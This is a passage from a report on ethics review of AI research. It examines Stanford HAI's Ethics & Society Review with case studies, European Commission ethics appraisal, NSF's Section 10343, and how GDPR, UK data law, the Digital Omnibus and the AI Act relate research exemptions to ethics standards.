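Every applicant submits an ESR statement with the proposal. It runs from one page to several, depending on the project's size and topic, and has two parts. In one, the researchers describe the risks to the society they are studying, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the other, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain which design decisions put the principles into practice. For instance, a team that sees a risk of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm might propose that researchers audit all such algorithms for under-represented groups, and then say how it will collect the data for its own audit.

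The ESR added the part about principles and design after early applicants named risks but argued that those risks were unlikely. It also asks applicants what would happen if a company outside their control copied the work. An American review board applying the Common Rule cannot consider that question.

HAI then judges the proposals on their merits and sends only those it would like to fund to the ESR panel. This saves the panel a lot of reading and keeps ethics out of the first ranking, where a strong method might have made up for a serious risk. The drawback is that HAI already wants to fund a project before anyone considers its ethics.

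The panel consists of Stanford faculty from fields including computer science, medicine, history and philosophy. At least two of them read each proposal, one from roughly the same field as the applicants and one with a complementary perspective. Each panellist writes comments and scores their level of concern from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"). The chairs use the scores, which applicants never see, to pick proposals for the whole panel to discuss and to help decide which teams must reply. Keeping the scores private probably prevents some haggling over them, but one engineer complained that the comments gave no real sense of how serious the board thought each issue was.

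All applicants receive anonymous comments from the two panellists who read their proposal. Some are also told that the ESR will recommend their project and that they needn't reply. The others must respond in writing. One of the ESR's chairs handles the correspondence and passes each reply back to the panellists, so that they don't have to argue openly with their own colleagues. If emails don't resolve the issues, the two sides meet. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the whole exchange takes one to two weeks. The researchers' replies, including any commitments, are added to the original statement.

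Finally, the ESR panel sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money. The panel may recommend against a project but regards this as a last resort, and HAI insisted on keeping the final decision. Like the Alan Turing Institute's panel, it therefore cannot refuse a project by itself. The funding condition guarantees that researchers go through the process, but not that they satisfy the panel.

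### An AI tutor

One of the first large grants was for a new generation of AI tutoring systems. Six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology planned to test them online and in schools. They wrote in their statement that the tools would make teachers more effective, and would teach on their own only where no human teacher was available. The panel had three worries about this.

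It asked what in the design would make the system aid teachers rather than replace them. It also asked whether the data would include pupils from varied backgrounds, how the team would recruit them, and what the system would learn to do if the researchers rewarded it for keeping pupils engaged over the long term.

That last worry is the least obvious. Suppose an hour of extra attention raises a struggling pupil's chance of finishing a course from 30% to 35%, and an average pupil's from 60% to 80%. A system designed to maximise the number of finishers will assign those hours to average pupils. The pupils most likely to drop out, who are disproportionately poor, will get the least help, even though nobody programmed the system to neglect them and its overall results will look excellent.

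On jobs, the researchers cited work that ranks teachers among the workers AI is least likely to displace, and committed to designing the systems on the assumption that a teacher would be present. On data, they put a colleague who specialises in inclusive education in charge and promised to test whether the system worked for different groups. On the reward, they said the research aimed in part to find an answer, and promised to work with experts in educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these responses and approved the proposal.

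The answers vary in strength. Anyone can check later whether the team tested the system on different groups. Designing for a teacher in the room is also a definite commitment, though it is unclear how this applies to the online trials. It also would not stop a school district from buying the finished product and cutting staff. The answer about the reward is mostly a promise to keep thinking. That may be reasonable, since nobody could solve the problem in a two-week exchange of emails, but somebody needs to ask again once the system exists.

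### A stress sensor for the workplace

The other case went less well. Faculty in medicine and electrical engineering applied for a seed grant to develop a way to sense stress at work without invasive equipment. In their statement, they recognised that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use it to watch people. They proposed no principles or design features to prevent this, and gave only an assurance that they would take privacy and users' control seriously.

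The panel asked for specific features, and one panellist pointed the team to earlier work on telling participants their own stress levels at the end of a study. After a meeting with a chair, the researchers replied in writing about how they would protect their data. This didn't address the main worry, which was what an employer might do with a commercial version of the sensor, because a company that buys the sensor will collect its own data.

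The researchers eventually committed to explaining the privacy-preserving parts of their design, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The ESR decided that this was appropriate to the level of risk and recommended the grant. The commitment is easy to keep and to check, and it could influence other engineers who build on the work. It would do little to protect a warehouse worker whose manager bought the sensor from someone who had never read the papers. The panel could have asked the team to process readings on the worker's own device, so that the employer would never receive them, though that might have been a lot to demand of a small exploratory project.

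For a seed grant on interpreting satellite images, the panel asked for even less, making suggestions without asking the team to respond. The team thought authoritarian states might use its models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to train their own. Panellists replied that naming malicious use doesn't prevent it, and that the argument relied on an assumption about which data such states would prefer.

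### The first-year evaluation

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals that HAI wanted to fund, 6 for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all 6 large teams and 10 of the 35 seed teams to respond, and 3 of those 10 had to respond more than once. It eventually supported every proposal. That could mean the exchanges fixed whatever was wrong, or that the panel was reluctant to reject proposals. At least one panellist would have liked to veto several projects.

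Bernstein and colleagues compared the issues that the 35 seed teams wrote about with the further issues that panellists raised. These were the commonest:

| Issue | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an institutional review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
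| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panellists found something new in 26 of the 35 projects, which is decent evidence that outsiders notice things a team has missed. But 18 of those 26 were among the 25 projects whose researchers did not have to reply, so they could read about a new risk and do nothing. Panellists were also much better at finding problems than at solving them, and offered specific remedies for only 6 projects.

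The evaluation also included a survey of the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 projects replied. All the respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, although 37% of those who did not have to respond to the panel would do so only if required. Overall, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, compared with 67% of those who had responded to the panel.

The 58% is imprecise because so few projects replied. The ESR's confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%, and it does not account for the 12 projects that did not answer. If the ESR had influenced none of those, the share for all 35 would be about 38%. The survey also left out the six large grants, where the panel had pressed every team for a response.

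"Influenced" is vague too. Researchers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty interviewed 16 grant-holders from 15 of the projects, and only four could name a concrete change. One had reorganised a study of well-being in buildings around how to protect privacy. Another had changed how the team worked with local experts. Six more said it was too early to tell but expected some effect, and five saw none. The last might have made a change, but the panel's comments were about data collection and the team had already collected the data, so even a review before funding can come too late.

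None of this shows what the researchers would have done without the ESR. The study had no comparison group, and nobody had recorded the applicants' attitudes or plans beforehand. Some had applied to HAI partly because of the ethics review, so they may have been readier than most to change a project or praise the process. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their analysis exploratory. Interviewees described changes to their projects in some detail, so the ESR plausibly changed a few, but the interviews can't be used to estimate how many projects it would change at another university.

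### Whether the panel should be able to refuse

Researchers were surprisingly willing to give the ESR more power. No survey respondent disagreed moderately or strongly with letting it reject an especially problematic proposal. Eleven interviewees agreed to some extent, but five of them wanted rejection only if a team had been given a proper chance to revise its plans and had refused to engage.

The doubts came mostly from engineers. One feared that applications would get a combined score for scientific merit and social good. Another thought that ethical worries about a result could make the research more important, which is true of a study that looks for discrimination in lending. A medical researcher pointed out that a review board gets into serious trouble if it approves harmful experiments, but nobody holds the ESR responsible if an approved project goes wrong, so it isn't clear how much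 authority the ESR should have.

This last objection is a good one and applies to funders generally. A possible reply is that the ESR doesn't certify projects as safe. It supported the first 41 because it judged their plans for reducing the risks suitable. But then it matters a great deal whether the teams carry out those plans, and the panel has the least influence after HAI has paid. Bernstein and colleagues wanted to use annual grant reports to ask whether a project had changed in ways that called for another conversation.

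Researchers mostly asked for more help, through examples, training and more specific questions. One said that the ESR never helped with the hard part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that many who asked for more material had not spent time on what was already there. They also admit that panellists, being academics, tend to act as reviewers, though their intended role is to coach researchers.

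### The ESR since its first year

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, involving more than 250 researchers and over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures in advice to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds science and engineering research. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%, loss of privacy in 45% and harm from a malfunctioning tool or model in 34%.

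These percentages show which subjects the review covers, not how dangerous the projects were, because staff count a risk whether the applicants raised and addressed it or the panel found it neglected. The form also prompts applicants with common concerns, which must raise some of the percentages.

The process worked better in a later case than it had with the stress sensor. A team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While using the examples in the ESR's form, the researchers realised that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought a tool so attractive to malicious users needed more than that. The researchers then did more than a form could have made them do if they had only wanted funding. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded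 that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR voluntarily. As a result, the ESR began work on a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

HAI still required the review in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* called for proposals by August and offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000. Proposals could be three pages long, including one page for the ESR statement. HAI listed the ESR's recommendations as one of seven selection criteria, along with others such as novelty and the team's credentials, but didn't say how much weight they carry. If HAI weighs them against the other six, strong science could make up for an ethical problem after all. The call also doesn't list progress on ethical commitments among the things winners must include in their final report.

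### The European Commission's ethics appraisal

The European Commission does something similar on a far larger scale. Its procedure took much of its present form under Horizon 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how it worked for European Research Council grants, which fund research chosen for excellence alone, and Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which support researchers' training and careers.

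All applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and those who declared any had to attach an explanation. As at Stanford, the ethics review usually came after the scientific evaluation and covered only the proposals in line for funding. If a European Research Council proposal raised no immediate issues, the council's staff checked whether it needed full screening. Most Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals went to screening automatically. At least two independent experts carried out the screening, and serious or complex cases went to a deeper ethics assessment.

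Horizon Europe keeps this sequence of self-assessment, screening and full assessment. The experts can set requirements that become part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can check on a project while it runs. Under the programme's founding regulation, the Commission must reject or terminate a project that turns out to be ethically unacceptable. The regulation binds the Commission, which binds researchers by contract. A company doing the same work with its own money would not have to go through the appraisal.

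Horizon Europe also added AI to the issues that applicants have to consider. They must say whether their project develops or uses AI. If it does, they must say whether the system could stigmatise people or discriminate against them, whether it replaces or influences human decisions, and whether it could harm society or the environment, and they must answer a question about weapons. The team behind the eviction model would have to answer yes to the question about decisions and, if honest, say that it didn't yet know whether the model could discriminate.

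The European procedure has advantages over Stanford's because its experts don't work alongside the applicants, and a requirement in a grant agreement is easier to enforce than a promise in an addendum. Its reliance on a checklist is a weakness, because a team that overlooks a risk will tick "no", and whoever reads the form must then spot the omission. At Stanford, two academics read every statement, but they could not do that for thousands of proposals. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a larger ESR would need staff or junior researchers to filter out the low-risk half.

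### Section 10343 and the National Science Foundation

In Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major national research funder, until August 2024 to change its instructions to grant applicants. The text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Research ethics*, requires proposals to include ethical and societal considerations where these apply. NSF's director must evaluate these considerations, along with any relevant comments from peer reviewers, and let them affect awards "as deemed necessary".

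Applicants may describe foreseeable risks to society, ways to reduce them, and partnerships that could help, or they may state that no such risks are apparent. The section doesn't create a panel or require any exchange with applicants. A team that planned to link bank records to Twitter profiles could write that it foresaw no harm, and a peer reviewer with expertise in networks might well agree. Still, NSF would have had to ask every applicant covered by the section about these risks. The section also directs NSF to fund research into the risks and how to reduce them.

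NSF published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* on 27 August 2024, more than two weeks after the deadline, and accepted responses until 13 December. NSF asked how to identify such risks and how to account for them in proposals and merit review. It has since archived the request.

In its reply, Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF ask applicants about harms in the same place where they already write about the "broader impacts" of their research, meaning its benefits to society. Reviewers would consider how the project could harm society, whether the plan includes a way to detect harm, and whether the team is qualified to deal with it. HAI thought adding one or two people to existing review panels might take less time than setting up a separate process. The proposal is quite different from Stanford's own process. It would take fewer resources, but it would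 put ethics back into the same discussion as scientific merit.

NSF may be moving away from this idea. In 2026 the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, considered a proposal to rename "Broader Impacts" as "Societal Benefits", according to FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026). The proposal would also refine the definitions of both review criteria, which would leave room to mention harm. But a reviewer scoring "Societal Benefits" is less likely to think of harm unprompted.

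NSF could most obviously carry out section 10343 through its guide for applicants, which it is rewriting. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says that the new version will incorporate changes required by statute. The draft came out in June. In *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, Cobb (2026) lists the draft's most important changes, including immediate public access to papers, tighter research security, and a power to end grants because of "changes in priorities". The list does not include a requirement to discuss risks to society, but it is only a selection.

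Most of the argument over the draft has been about political control of grants. The June version followed rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget had proposed but not finished. In November, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF had received more than 3,000 comments and dropped that alignment, at least for now. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 scientific societies, welcomed the removal of "changes in priorities" as a ground for ending a grant, but warned that existing federal rules still allow it in some cases. A funder can attach any condition it likes to its money, so researchers who accept ethics review as a condition of funding may find others setting conditions for different reasons.

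NSF published a revised draft of the guide in October and took comments until 27 November. NSF (2026) aims to issue the final guide in the early to middle part of the fiscal year that began in October. Until then, applicants follow a guide that took effect in May 2024, three months before NSF asked the public how to carry out section 10343.

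## How ethics review fits with European data protection law

Data protection law is mandatory, unlike a funder's ethics condition, which researchers can avoid by finding money elsewhere. In the EU the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both apply to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, known as the controller, must comply whether or not it has an ethics committee.

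Neither law applies to photographs of plankton, or to records that nobody could realistically trace to a person. The law usually still applies when names are replaced with codes, because whoever holds the key can still identify people. A council that sends coded housing records to a university is therefore still handling personal data. The university may not be, if it has no realistic means of identifying the families.

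### From a lawful basis to the research provisions

A project that uses personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in the GDPR. The main ones for research are consent, a legal obligation, the public interest and legitimate interests, according to the draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued the draft in April.

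The public interest basis needs support in legislation, such as a statute that gives universities the task of doing research. Private bodies can also use it if the legislation covers them. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their official tasks, so a council would probably use the public interest basis. A charity such as the Alan Turing Institute can use legitimate interests.

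Using information about health, ethnicity, religion and some other sensitive matters requires a further legal ground. This can be explicit consent, a specific law, or the person having "manifestly" made the information public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) also treats sensitive facts inferred from other data as sensitive information, so European law is clearer than the American Common Rule about a model that predicts people's sexual orientation from public data.

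An organisation that relies on legitimate interests should record its reasoning in a legitimate interests assessment. It identifies the interest, shows that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and uses a balancing test to check that the effect on the people concerned doesn't outweigh the interest. The EDPB thinks research can often carry significant weight in the test because it benefits society, even if the researchers work for profit. The team must weigh this interest against the effect on the people in the data, taking into account what they would reasonably expect. Safeguards can reduce the effect, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. If the remaining risks are too great, the team must add safeguards and repeat the test, or find another lawful basis.

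Under the test, the benefit to society counts in the project's favour, but only the interests and rights of the people whose data the team uses count against it. This imbalance matters for ethics because a model that would mostly hurt people outside the dataset could pass easily.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, such as the large-scale use of health records. The controller describes what it plans to do, assesses whether this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before starting, and the regulator can forbid the work.

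A DPIA can cover much of what an ethics reviewer would want to know. The EDPB tells researchers to look beyond privacy and consider whether the work could lead to discrimination, stigma or damage to someone's reputation. It also tells them to consider members of vulnerable groups, and the relatives and friends of the people in the data. But a team can complete a thorough DPIA without showing that its question is worth answering or that the right people will benefit from the answer.

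Projects that count as scientific research can also use the research provisions, which relax several duties. For example, a team can reuse data without showing that its new purpose is compatible with the old one, and can keep data for longer than usual. It can refuse to delete someone's record if deletion would seriously impair the research. If it got the data from another organisation, it may not have to inform everyone individually if that would take disproportionate effort.

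These provisions don't provide a lawful basis. In one of the EDPB's examples, a private institute has collected public social media posts to study how people write a dialect and wants to reuse them to develop a spelling app for a second study. The institute can skip the compatibility test, but still has to carry out a balancing test for the new use.

Article 89 requires safeguards in return for the relaxed duties. The team must use anonymous data if these are enough for the research, and otherwise coded data if possible. The EDPB would allow directly identifying data only if the research strictly needs them. The EDPB also lists many other possible safeguards, such as secure computing environments, penalties for re-identifying people, and approval or oversight by an ethics committee. Ethics review is therefore one possible safeguard under Article 89, but it isn't compulsory for every project.

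| Step | What it decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Whether the organisation has a legal ground for using the data | Whether the project is worth doing |
| Balancing test, for legitimate interests only | Whether the effect on the people in the data outweighs the interest | Harm to people outside the dataset |
| DPIA, for high-risk processing | How the organisation will reduce the risks, and whether it must consult the regulator | Whether those who bear the risks also benefit |
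| Research provisions and Article 89 safeguards | Which duties the team can relax, and how it must protect people in return | What others may do with the published results |

### Harm without personal data

None of these steps applies to a project without personal data. A team that maps a refugee camp from satellite images may never identify any residents, and so may have nothing to put in a DPIA, even though the map could endanger them.

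Anonymising data can have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital fully anonymises its records, and researchers then find that a small ethnic group has an unusually high rate of a disease that is expensive to treat. Insurers might raise premiums for the whole group, including people who have never been to the hospital. The GDPR covers the anonymisation but not the analysis that follows. Anonymisation is still the right choice because it protects the patients from exposure, but someone else has to consider the possible harm to the group.

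The EDPB partly does this for genetic research on isolated populations. It recommends an information campaign in the community that explains the expected risks and benefits for the group, and it wants researchers to reduce any risk of discrimination or stigma. This is good advice, but most data projects that could harm a group don't involve an isolated community that researchers could visit.

### How the Turing connects the two assessments

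Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute complete a data protection assessment before ethics review, and paragraph 9 of the Institute's ethics policy explains how the two are connected. The two processes overlap in the balancing test, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the research provisions.

The institute encourages its researchers to rely on legitimate interests where possible. The researcher carries out the balancing test, and the institute's data protection manager reviews it. If the manager is unsure or wants a second opinion, they can ask the ethics panel. The manager takes the panel's opinion into account but doesn't have to follow it.

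The arrangement for DPIAs is much the same. The institute considers its research "highly likely" to need one. Two sections of its form are about "ethical privacy impacts [on the individual]", and the manager can send the researcher's answers to the panel.

This is a sensible use of the panel, because the balancing test requires a judgement about fairness as well as legal knowledge. A data protection officer can tell whether a lawful basis is available, but may know no better than anyone else how a tenant would feel about a prediction based on a child's school records. But the panel usually hears only about cases that already worry the manager. It may also check a sample of the other balancing tests at least once every two years, and a sample of DPIA answers from time to time, but it doesn't have to do either.

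The division of labour could also leave a gap in the review of harm to groups. The Alan Turing Institute mostly excludes the effects of research on individuals from the panel's work because it considers them largely covered by its data protection process. The panel can still consider ethical issues about people and their data, especially consent and safeguarding, and can reach a different conclusion from the data protection staff. But harm to a group doesn't fit naturally into a form about privacy and the individual, so both sets of reviewers could miss it unless the researcher raises it in the ethics application.

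The institute holds that researchers can rely on the research provisions in data protection law, which it calls the research exemption, only if they can demonstrate that they are working within an ethical framework. They do so through the ethics review. Researchers whose projects don't need a review can volunteer for one to support their case for using the exemption.

The order is slightly awkward because a team completes the data protection assessment before the ethics review that supports its use of the research provisions. A careful data protection manager would treat that use as provisional until the panel has given its opinion. This sequence is also a good reason to require researchers to wait for the opinion. The institute prefers that they wait but does not require it, so a team could start reusing data under the research provisions before it has the evidence the institute expects.

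### When the law doesn't need consent but ethics does

People often confuse two meanings of consent. It can be the lawful basis for using someone's data, or the person's agreement to take part in research. The EDPB distinguishes between them. Agreement to take part protects people's dignity and integrity, and ethical standards or other laws may require it, but the GDPR doesn't. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, also warns researchers not to confuse the two.

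One of the EDPB's examples shows how ethics review and data protection law can differ. Psychologists want to study how heavy use of social media affects young adults, and plan to collect health information from public profiles. They check the platform's settings and find that profiles are public only if users choose to make them public. The EDPB accepts that the psychologists can rely on legitimate interests and don't need consent. The psychologists replace names with codes, tell users about the study through the platform, and let them object.

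An ethics panel could reasonably want more, and might ask for consent from everyone in the study. Someone who wrote about an eating disorder on a public profile may have hoped to reach other people with the same illness and never thought of researchers. The chance to object helps only if the person notices a message from a stranger and feels able to reply. The psychologists could answer that the most unwell people are the least likely to respond, so requiring consent would make heavy users look healthier than they are.

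As a compromise, researchers could ask for consent before quoting anyone, since a search engine can often lead from a quotation to its author, and go ahead with the statistical work unless people object. This would not satisfy a reviewer who thinks that nobody should study a person's illness without asking, but it would protect people from the most likely harm.

Consent that a panel requires for ethical reasons can have legal consequences too. The EDPB lists consent among the safeguards that a team can adopt under Article 89 when it has a different lawful basis. A team that asks for consent as a safeguard must respect people's answers. If a user refuses to let the psychologists quote a post, the psychologists can't quote it anyway by relying on legitimate interests.

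In some projects, the law discourages consent as the lawful basis because people may not feel free to refuse. The EDPB mentions pupils, prisoners and unemployed people, and advises controllers not to rely on consent if there is any doubt that people feel free to refuse. These are often the people an ethics committee most wants researchers to ask for consent. A team can meet both demands by using the public interest as its lawful basis while asking each person to take part and accepting a refusal.

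The Alan Turing Institute takes a similar position. It prefers legitimate interests as the legal basis, mainly for practical reasons, especially when researchers use large datasets from other organisations. It thinks consent may suit a project better when people take part directly. It also accepts that a project may still need consent for ethical reasons even if its legal basis is legitimate interests.

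### When a lawful project is refused

Suppose an energy supplier offers the institute coded billing records for 200,000 households. The supplier wants a model that predicts which customers will stay after a price rise, and plans to sell the model to other suppliers.

The data protection assessment might go smoothly. The work is original research, and the institute's staff would keep the records in a secure environment and delete them at the end. Nobody would use them to make decisions about the 200,000 households, so little in the households' interests would weigh against the project in the balancing test. The DPIA might show no remaining high risk.

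The harm would begin when other suppliers used the model to raise prices most for the customers least likely to leave. Many of those customers might be old, ill or without internet access, and hardly any would be in the original dataset. Each supplier would need its own lawful basis for using the model on its customers, so data protection law might prevent some of the harm later. But each supplier would write its own balancing test, after the model had been built.

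An ethics panel could see all this before the work began. At the institute, the panel would refer the project to the chief executive, who could refuse it even though the data protection forms were in order, because a lawful basis allows an organisation to use data but doesn't oblige it to. It might be better to offer the supplier a different project, in which the model goes only to the energy regulator, who could use it to find out which customers need protection from price rises. If the supplier insisted on selling the model, the chief executive would be justified in refusing.

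The panel's approval cannot override the law. Without a lawful basis for using the records, the institute would have to reject the project, however much good the panel expected from it.

### Where UK law refers to ethics

The GDPR's binding articles don't make ethics review a general condition of research, but one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) links consent to ethical standards. Consent normally has to be for a specific purpose, which is difficult if researchers are collecting data for studies that nobody has designed yet. Under the recital, people can consent to an area of research if this is in keeping with recognised ethical standards.

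The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts this idea into the binding text of the UK GDPR. Consent to an area of scientific research is valid if it meets the usual standard in every other way and three further conditions hold:

- the researchers can't fully identify their purposes when they ask for consent;
- asking for consent to the whole area is consistent with generally recognised ethical standards in that area of research;
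- people can consent to only part of the research, as far as its purposes allow.

The Act doesn't require an ethics committee to confirm the second condition, but a committee's approval would be useful evidence.

The EDPB explains how such consent should work in the EU, where it is known as broad consent. "Scientific research" alone is too vague, but an area such as cancer research or criminology can be specific enough. To make up for the missing detail, researchers should keep people informed as new projects begin, for instance through a website or newsletter. They should also consider independent oversight. An existing ethics board may be enough, but researchers must check that it pays enough attention to how projects use personal data.

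In the EDPB's example, a network of university hospitals asks patients for broad consent to research in a range of medical disciplines. An independent ethics committee must approve each project that uses the records. The hospitals add new data for five years and then have to ask each patient for consent again. Ethics review matters here because patients can't foresee the research they have agreed to, so somebody has to examine each project on their behalf.

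The 2025 Act also defines scientific research for the UK GDPR. The definition covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. It can include technological development, but a public health study counts only if researchers conduct it in the public interest. The definition doesn't mention ethics, so a UK company could argue that its work is scientific research even though no ethics committee has seen it. By contrast, the Alan Turing Institute expects researchers to show that they are working within an ethical framework.

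UK law gives ethics approval a much more direct effect in medicine. Researchers generally can't use the research provisions if they are processing data to make decisions about particular people in the dataset, unless the work is approved medical research. The approval must come from a research ethics committee that the Health Research Authority recognises or has set up, or from a body that certain public or research institutions, including NHS bodies and universities, have appointed to assess the ethics of research on people. With this approval, a hospital could use the research provisions for a trial in which an algorithm's results change each patient's treatment.

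The eviction project isn't medical, so it could not use this exception. The university may be able to use the research provisions while it builds the model, because it makes no decisions about particular families at that stage. Once the council starts to flag families, it is making such decisions, and an ethics panel's approval could not bring that stage within the research provisions. The council would then have to meet the ordinary duties in full, which is another reason for it to seek a new review before it applies the model to named families.

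### The proposed EU definition of scientific research

EU law may soon link ethics and research more closely. The GDPR's articles don't define scientific research, so the EDPB has proposed six factors for recognising it:

- a methodical and systematic approach;
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field;
- results that others can verify and that the researchers share;
- independence from outside pressure;
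- the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways.

Controllers can presume that work with all six factors is scientific research. If any factor is missing, the controller must justify its claim that the work qualifies. The EDPB gives the example of a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits the project to the university's ethics board and publishes the results. This counts as scientific research even though the start-up may profit from it. A retailer that analyses customers' purchases to plan its marketing has none of the six factors and doesn't qualify.

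The EDPB's consultation on the guidelines was open until 25 June, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). The guidelines don't cover national laws on research, which can add requirements.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, sets out the text and the dispute over it. Under the proposal, research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways. It must also aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and "adhere to ethical standards in the relevant research area". It can include technological development and may serve a commercial interest.

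This would make ethics part of the legal test. A regulator might decide that a company that ignored the ethical standards of its field wasn't doing scientific research. The company would then no longer be able to rely on the research provisions, and would have to show, for example, that its reuse of customers' data was compatible with the original purpose.

But the Commission's wording doesn't require anyone to review a project, and the test can only be as demanding as the standards in each field. Medicine has detailed standards and a long history of ethics committees. McKee found that most machine learning papers that collect data from people report no independent review, so a team could argue that going without one is normal. A regulator might reply that common practice and ethical standards differ, but would need recognised standards to refer to.

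#### Rival definitions in Parliament

Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats lead the European Parliament's work on the proposal. Their joint draft report in June 2026 left the Commission's definition largely in place, but they have since tabled opposing definitions. According to Wyber, Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Kaljurand's drops the sentence about commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

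Other members want no definition because they fear it would let more organisations claim the lighter duties. Wyber, writing for an organisation that represents researchers, universities and libraries, calls this concern legitimate but thinks a definition would give researchers more certainty. Without one, regulators and courts would have to decide case by case who qualifies.

The members also disagree about AI. Some amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can be scientific research if the work meets the general conditions. Others, from parties on the far left and far right, would exclude developing and training AI. A blanket exclusion seems hard to defend, since it could exclude a university team that trains a model to study discrimination. But if all AI development counted as research, a company could use the research provisions to train a commercial product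 on data that people had given it for another purpose. A requirement to follow ethical standards might help to separate these cases, but only if somebody checks that the standards are followed.

#### The Council's position

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their approach during 2026. Their first draft dropped the Commission's definition. In its place, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) had a recital listing elements for judging whether work is scientific research, such as a systematic method. In the Council's own copy of an early draft, the same recital also includes a call for "reliability, honesty, respect and accountability". In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed the removal of the definition.

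In a later paper, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed restoring the definition, in a form that drew on the EDPB's published guidelines. Its principles were independence, a contribution to the public interest, the development of knowledge, transparent and verifiable results, and a systematic method "in line with ethical standards". This wording applies ethical standards to how researchers work. The Commission's version would apply them to the research as a whole, which might make it easier to object to a project that uses careful methods for a harmful purpose.

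EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that they had failed to agree on an earlier compromise two weeks before. The position also affects which projects need a data protection assessment. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation.

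Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, responded on 27 November with its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*. It supports having a definition and welcomes the progress in the Council's text, but wants the definition to depend on the nature and methods of the research, not on whether the work is likely to lead to innovation. That would allow for basic and exploratory research, and for studies that repeat earlier work to check it. Science Europe also wants the definition to uphold rigorous ethical standards. Its point about repeated studies is strong, because science depends on them, yet a team that checks an old result may not apply knowledge "in novel ways".

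None of these proposals is law. The Council has a position, but the Parliament doesn't yet, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. The two can begin negotiating only after the Parliament adopts its position, and Rijo found no date for a vote in the Council's document. Negotiations had not begun when Science Europe published its statement in late November. Until both institutions agree on a text and formally adopt it, the GDPR continues to apply without a definition in its articles.

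### The AI Act's research exclusion

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, doesn't apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. On 29 June 2026 the Council adopted amendments that set fixed dates for applying some of the Act's rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as maintaining the law's main provisions. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE) has asked for clearer wording, so that joint public-private research doesn't become subject too early to all the duties of a company that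 provides AI. Under a recital to the Act, research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but the exclusion doesn't depend on an ethics review. A university in the EU that built an eviction model purely for research could therefore be outside the AI Act while still having to comply with the GDPR. A local council that began using the model on real families could no longer rely on the exclusion.

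## Requirements in other countries and in cross-border projects

A team that has satisfied European law may need further approvals if it has a partner or data outside Europe. The United States, China, Canada and Brazil all have rules on ethics review and privacy, but they connect the two differently. The Brazilian credit project is a useful test of these rules because it combined a bank's existing records with Twitter profiles, and its main risk was to people outside the study.

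### The United States

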